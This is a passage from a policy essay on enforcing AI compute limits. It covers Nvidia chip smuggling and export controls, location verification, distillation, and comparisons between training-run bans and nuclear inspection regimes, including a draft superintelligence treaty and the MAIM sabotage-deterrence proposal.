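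Huang also testified that some Megaspeed staff had not wanted visiting Nvidia employees to examine their systems, so Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports. A supplier can punish a refusal at once, without proving a violation, whereas the IAEA has to persuade its Board and then the Security Council. But suppliers lose revenue when they cut off a customer, so they have a reason not to look too closely, which would lower r, the chance that a monitor acts on what it finds.

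Tracking chips after delivery would depend less on the buyer's cooperation. CNAS proposed software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China. One way is to time how long the chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, a reply that fast would rule out mainland China.

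An owner could disconnect the chip, but its failure to respond would be a reason to inspect. The check would fail if someone copied the chip's secret key into another device nearer the server, so it relies on the same security features that researchers have repeatedly broken. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that the company would use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence to curb smuggling, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Bills to tighten the controls, including the Chip Security Act, have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

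### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers were behind American ones in early 2024, about 16 months after the first chip export controls. *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, in The Straits Times, reports estimates of the gap from industry insiders, who put it at a year or more, and from one investor, who put it at two to three years. They also described Chinese companies building on Llama, which Meta releases for anyone to use. This suggests that chips were not the only problem, since a company short only of chips would have had less need of American designs.

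The evidence of a chip shortage is stronger. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, which would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. Even with these chips, China would have had only about 9 per cent of the world total. Without them, the same work would take 50 per cent longer, so a 90-day training run would take 135 days. This assumes that developers share the chips evenly, but it gives a rough idea of how much delay smuggling may have prevented.

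Smuggled chips also cost more, sometimes about twice the manufacturer's price, which is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one with government support.

Chinese policy is partly responsible for the shortage, and therefore for any delay since mid-2025. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and to help its own industry it has generally discouraged companies from buying American chips. It made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware).

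Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). That December, he said they had not slowed Chinese progress (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who sponsored a bill to tighten the controls, credited America's AI lead largely to its dominance in computing power. Huang's view needs independent support because his company sells the chips. Ricketts's point doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States could have led in computing without the controls.

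Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced with unlimited chips. Export controls could have caused a delay even if the gap is narrowing, since it might have closed sooner without them. The chip shortage and higher prices make some delay likely, but the evidence does not support an estimate in months.

### Rented computing, domestic chips and American answers

Chinese companies could move training abroad without smuggling chips, because the rules generally restricted where a chip went and not who used it over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

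On 19 November 2026, a new US rule closed much of this gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it requires a licence to supply restricted chips to any data centre that gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres that share work count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the rule simply by splitting a large run among several.

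Like a monitoring regime, the rule also requires exporters to check that a data centre knows who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Sending restricted chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Companies that use this exemption must file monthly reports of the products, quantities and users, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect on training is still unknown.

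Chinese developers can substitute domestic chips, but training on them can still take more time and engineering. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Those chips are improving, and Huawei has said its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Nvidia and AMD say that tighter controls risk speeding up the growth of China's chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). This is plausible because a company that cannot import chips has more reason to buy local ones, much as nuclear export controls may have pushed some states to make their own centrifuges. But Beijing was supporting its chipmakers anyway. Even if the companies are right, the controls could delay Chinese developers for several years before domestic chips catch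 up.

Developers can also save computing by training on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into Chinese industry (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

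An American official said the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

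If Washington's explanation is correct, chip controls are weakest against developers that follow closely behind the leaders. A distilled model can copy some but not all of its teacher's skills with much less computing, and someone must train the teacher first. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Chip controls might therefore do more to stop Chinese companies from taking the lead than to keep them far behind.

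## How far the weapons record applies to AI training runs

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on large training runs, so predictions about such a ban rely on an analogy with weapons programmes. The analogy has four premises: a large run needs scarce equipment that outsiders can see, it lasts long enough for inspectors to catch it, inspectors can check it without taking secrets, and governments respond to a violation. If all four hold, monitoring should delay or deter training runs about as well as it has delayed or deterred nuclear programmes.

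Baker sees the weapons record as encouraging for AI. The strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans detected the few serious violations that anyone is known to have attempted. Each of these systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. On this view, the lack of a strong system for AI today is no reason to think governments cannot build one.

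### Equipment that is scarce and visible

The largest training runs need advanced chips, which few companies make, and a hall full of them needs a conspicuous cooling plant. But the chips also have lawful uses, and an operator could switch a data centre from serving users to training a new model by changing the software. Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But only a few countries have enrichment plants, whereas every large data centre would pose this problem under a training ban.

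The equipment needed also shrinks every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty to stop anyone building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would need the following:

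| Years from now | Computing needed | H100 chips for a one-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 |

After a little over two years, the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. After four years, a developer could also stay just below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP and still train a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. By contrast, physics fixes the amount of work needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, although better centrifuges can do that work in a smaller plant.

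A regime could lower its threshold each year, as Baker recommends, but the rule would then cover many more lawful users. Governments would also have to agree to each change. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls and decides by consensus. Critics accuse Russia, a member, of blocking updates to the group's control lists. The draft treaty would let its technical head change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

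Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, because a limit on computing alone cannot stop this erosion. A single invention might not give regulators the warning that steady progress would. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

### Three months to catch a run

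A large training run takes about three months, whereas nuclear programmes have taken years. In a simple model where the chance of going undetected for T years is exp(−λT), a yearly detection rate λ of 0.3 gives a three-month run a 93 per cent chance of finishing undetected. That risk of detection deters only actors who would lose at least 13 times as much if caught as they would gain if undetected.

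The odds change if building the data centre counts as part of the project, or if inspectors monitor the site continuously. The second row of the next table assumes that construction takes two years. The third assumes that a monitor would take a month, on average, to notice a run, so λ is 12.

| Project | Chance of finishing unseen | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month run at an existing site | 93% | 13 |
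| Two years of building, then the run | 51% | 1 |
| Three-month run under continuous monitoring | 5% | 0.05 |

Construction time helps inspectors only if they can act on what they see. Data centres are legal, and inspectors can learn little about a data centre's future use while it is half-built. The draft treaty addresses this by banning any unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owning a hidden cluster above that size would itself be a violation, so inspectors could act before the first run began. An owner whose cluster was not found by then could carry out run after run, each adding only three months in which it might be detected.

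A violator might build underground to avoid detection, but construction would take longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, says that underground data centres take three to five times as long to build. If a project above ground takes two years, as assumed here, one underground would take six to ten. At an unchanged detection rate, the chance of finishing unseen would fall to between 5 and 15 per cent. If building underground cut the detection rate to a third, the six-year project would have a 54 per cent chance, slightly better than the two-year project above ground.

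Continuous monitoring works only at sites that inspectors know about, and it is less effective when the response is slow. If governments took a month to stop a run, inspectors would have to detect it in the first two months, and the violator's chance of success would rise from 5 to 14 per cent.

A low threshold makes speed even more important. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would pass that in about seven hours. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes seven to ten days. Periodic visits could not catch a seven-hour violation before it ended, so inspectors would have to approve runs in advance and stay on site, as the draft treaty provides for all runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

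### What a year of delay is worth

A year's delay matters more in a field that is moving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of leading AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. At the reported pace, the time horizon would double about 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold. It would grow about threefold in six months, which is roughly how long American agencies thought the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran.

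The factor of ten describes a gap between competitors. If one developer falls a year behind the others, its models can handle tasks only a tenth as long as its rivals' models can. If enforcement delays every developer by a year, no such gap opens, and the world gains a year to prepare, however fast the field had been moving. A violator that gained a year on rivals who obeyed the rules would lead by the same factor of ten. Fast progress therefore increases b, the gain from an undetected violation, as well as the disadvantage of being delayed.

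The figure comes mainly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. It does not measure how dangerous a model is or how well it does a whole job. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did less well on tasks that need judgement. METR, the nonprofit that produced the figure, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

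The pace is also uncertain. METR (2026) said in January that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Its original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a year's delay would hold back a 3.3-fold increase. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons and slower growth than forecasts based on METR's chart.

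One set of company data falls between these positions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026. By October they completed 46 per cent of those, and 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Their success rate on the longer tasks in October was higher than their rate on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. At METR's latest pace, it would have nearly quadrupled. A year's delay probably makes a three- to tenfold difference to the length of research tasks that agents can manage, but nobody has a comparable figure for danger.

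### Inspection without theft

States have accepted considerable intrusion under nuclear agreements. Nearly all disclose where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. But he expects governments to be less willing to pay for AI inspections as long as they treat AI security as a fairly low priority.

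The need to protect secrets has also prevented agreements on verification. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about companies' confidential information. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because an inspector with access to a model's files could copy the entire product, which is not possible with a reactor.

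Under the draft treaty, inspectors would see all the code and have supervised access to all the training data before any run above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could complete in one to three weeks. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not remove data or storage devices, but they could remember what they read. The jointly guarded computing centres that Baker and colleagues propose would expose much less, but nobody has built one. For now, inspectors cannot examine a training run without learning secrets, though research could change that.

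### What follows detection

Inspectors rarely have the power to stop what they find, so the response depends on governments. Detection brought an overwhelming response in Iraq after 1991, but a weak one in Syria while Russia protected Assad.

A government has much stronger tools against a company in its own territory than against another state, since it can cut the company's power or seize its chips within a day. A response to another state's illegal training would face the same vetoes and alliances as a response to illegal weapons.

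A late response would also achieve less than one against a weapons programme. Inspectors in Iraq could demolish a laboratory, and North Korea's fuel rods stayed in storage for eight years. A finished AI model is a set of files, and its owner can copy them to another country before anyone reaches the data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not feasibly stop people using models already released for public download. Rollback may therefore be nearly impossible once a run has succeeded and the files have spread.

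### Companies, states and small groups

The actors that might break a training ban differ greatly in what they could lose. The assessments that follow are inferences from weapons programmes and ordinary law enforcement.

Monitoring would probably deter a company with valuable assets, if its government wanted to enforce the ban. A leading developer employs hundreds of people who could report a violation, as could the chip suppliers and cloud providers it depends on. Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers and banks reported independently. The main doubt is that the profit from a violation could far exceed the penalty. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion expected a forbidden model to earn it another €10 billion. The largest fine that the EU's AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models would be €300 million, which would deter the company only if the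 chance of detection were above 97 per cent. To deter it when detection is less certain, penalties would have to include prison or the loss of the business.

A state that depends on others for chips and protection would probably be deterred too, as South Korea and Taiwan eventually were. They relied on imported reactor fuel much as such a state would rely on imported chips, but a chip supplier has less lasting influence because chips keep working for years after delivery, while reactors regularly need new fuel. Rented computing is more like fuel, because the provider can cut it off at once. The threat of withholding chips would weaken if China became a second source of advanced ones, much as the spread of reactor suppliers has weakened American influence over nuclear programmes.

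The record gives little reason to expect that outside punishment would deter a rival great power, but great powers sometimes accept monitoring when both sides benefit from the limits. Under the START I treaty, in force from 1994, American and Russian inspectors could permanently monitor certain facilities in each other's countries. A dispute about something else can end this monitoring, however. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check as well as before. Monitoring between the United States and China might therefore reassure both and give early warning of a large violation. It probably would not stop a government that had decided to exceed the limits, though chip controls might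 slow it.

Small groups cannot yet assemble enough chips for a leading training run, so scarcity stops them whether or not they fear punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to deter states, but would withhold chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Aum Shinrikyo's history suggests that fear of the police would disrupt a group's work without changing its aims.

However, a group could more easily modify a model that someone else has released. The draft treaty would ban modifications that take more than 10²³ FLOP, but 16 unmonitored H100 chips could do that much computing in about six months. Monitoring would have little effect on smaller modifications. A group that expected a raid could also publish its model within minutes, just as Aum brought forward its sarin attack because it expected a raid.

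### A treaty with agreed enforcement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under their proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move large clusters into monitored sites within 120 days. A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the coalition's Executive Council could order extra monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions.

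As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

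The treaty improves on some older ones. A member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Whistleblowers and their families would be eligible for asylum abroad, which the NPT does not offer.

The proposed AI treaty's weakest point is the vote needed for a challenge inspection. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, and every such inspection would need their consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The United States and China could each still use their own intelligence agencies and take Protective Actions without asking the Council first, so against a great power the AI treaty would rely on the threat of force.

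On paper, leaving the agreement would be difficult, because a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. But Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the NPT and accepted the sanctions that followed, and a great power would have even less reason to hand over its chips. They suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch that would permanently disable the other's clusters. That would make a violation easier to punish, but it would also give each side a weapon against the other's economy.

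Another objection is that keeping the chips makes breakout too quick. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on strong monitoring to make up for the shorter warning. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose starting with transparency measures.

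### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. In their account, no state would try, because each would expect this response. Inspections could still help, because a government that let rivals see its work would give them less reason to attack.

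The main argument for MAIM is that states would sabotage rivals' AI projects even if no one adopted it as a policy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage, so the useful task is to make the resulting threats more stable. The history of Iran's nuclear programme supports the prediction that states attack projects they fear. It gives less support to the idea that the threat of attack deters such projects, since Iran kept enriching uranium after years of sabotage.

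Sabotage requires good information about the target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime based on the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China probably could not see enough. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but progress also comes from new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built at relatively low cost, and American officials said it had surprised them. A government might miss such a breakthrough, or attack a large cloud-computing project that it mistook for an attempt to build superintelligence.

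MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects to the threat itself, because nobody has defined which projects would justify an attack and because sabotage may not be able to stop progress. MIRI favours a rival proposal, but the second objection fits the weapons record, in which estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet range from almost none to two years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers may learn to protect themselves against hacking. States could then carry out their threats only with missiles, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable.

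The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, winning has to be worth at least 102 to justify a strike when π is one half, but 910 when π is one tenth. Reliable retaliation keeps π low, so both sides can safely wait. Under the model's assumptions, the winner of an AI race dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. This helps explain why MAIM depends on sabotage before a system is finished, but also why a frightened government cannot safely wait for better evidence.

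On past evidence, agreed limits have delayed weapons programmes longer than sabotage has. North Korea's freeze delayed its first nuclear test by about eight years, while the June 2025 strikes on Iran delayed its programme by about six months and led to inspectors losing their access. The comparison is rough, since one government had accepted a deal and the other had not. MAIM also has a practical advantage over the treaty, because it can begin without anyone's consent. But some of the stabilising measures it needs, such as agreed limits and ways to check them, would make it more like the treaty.

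### How enforcement could speed up a race

Both proposals could hasten the work they are meant to prevent. After Israel attacked the Osirak reactor, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent within days of the explosion at Natanz in 2021. A government that expected an attack on its AI projects might likewise hide them, try to finish them before the attack, or strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that rivals who fear an American lead in AI may be tempted into conflict to prevent it, even if the United States has no plan to threaten them.

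If developers know when a ban will begin, the treaty itself creates a rush to train models before it does. Weak verification adds to the danger because, as Baker notes, a state that expects others to cheat has more reason to cheat first. Good monitoring should reduce that fear. A regime that announces strict limits before it can check them may therefore be worse than one that starts with modest limits it can enforce.

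A pause by one country alone would do little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they thought another country would reach the same level in perhaps a couple of years, unless the United States and China enforced the pause worldwide. Unequal restraints could also encourage the less restrained side to race for the lead.

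### Harms of monitoring

Monitoring AI would mean watching people as well as machines. The draft treaty provides for interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work and full-time auditors in some organisations. A government could use the same powers to track critics or favour particular companies. Supervised access to training data could expose medical records and other personal information, though the treaty would require inspectors to log what they read.

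Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument depends on a forecast about superintelligence, but the loss of privacy would begin as soon as the monitoring did, even if superintelligence were decades away. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would reduce the harm, but would be hardest to maintain in states that already lack independent courts.

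A ban would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but officials would have to judge in advance which projects were safe. Spying has a drawback too, because an agency that steals a rival's plans to check for violations can pass them to its own country's developers.

Even an honest register of data centres could endanger the state that supplied it. Scher and colleagues want large clusters kept in a limited number of declared places, partly because the clusters would then be easier to disable. Iran already argues that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets, and a government asked to list its data centres could raise the same objection.
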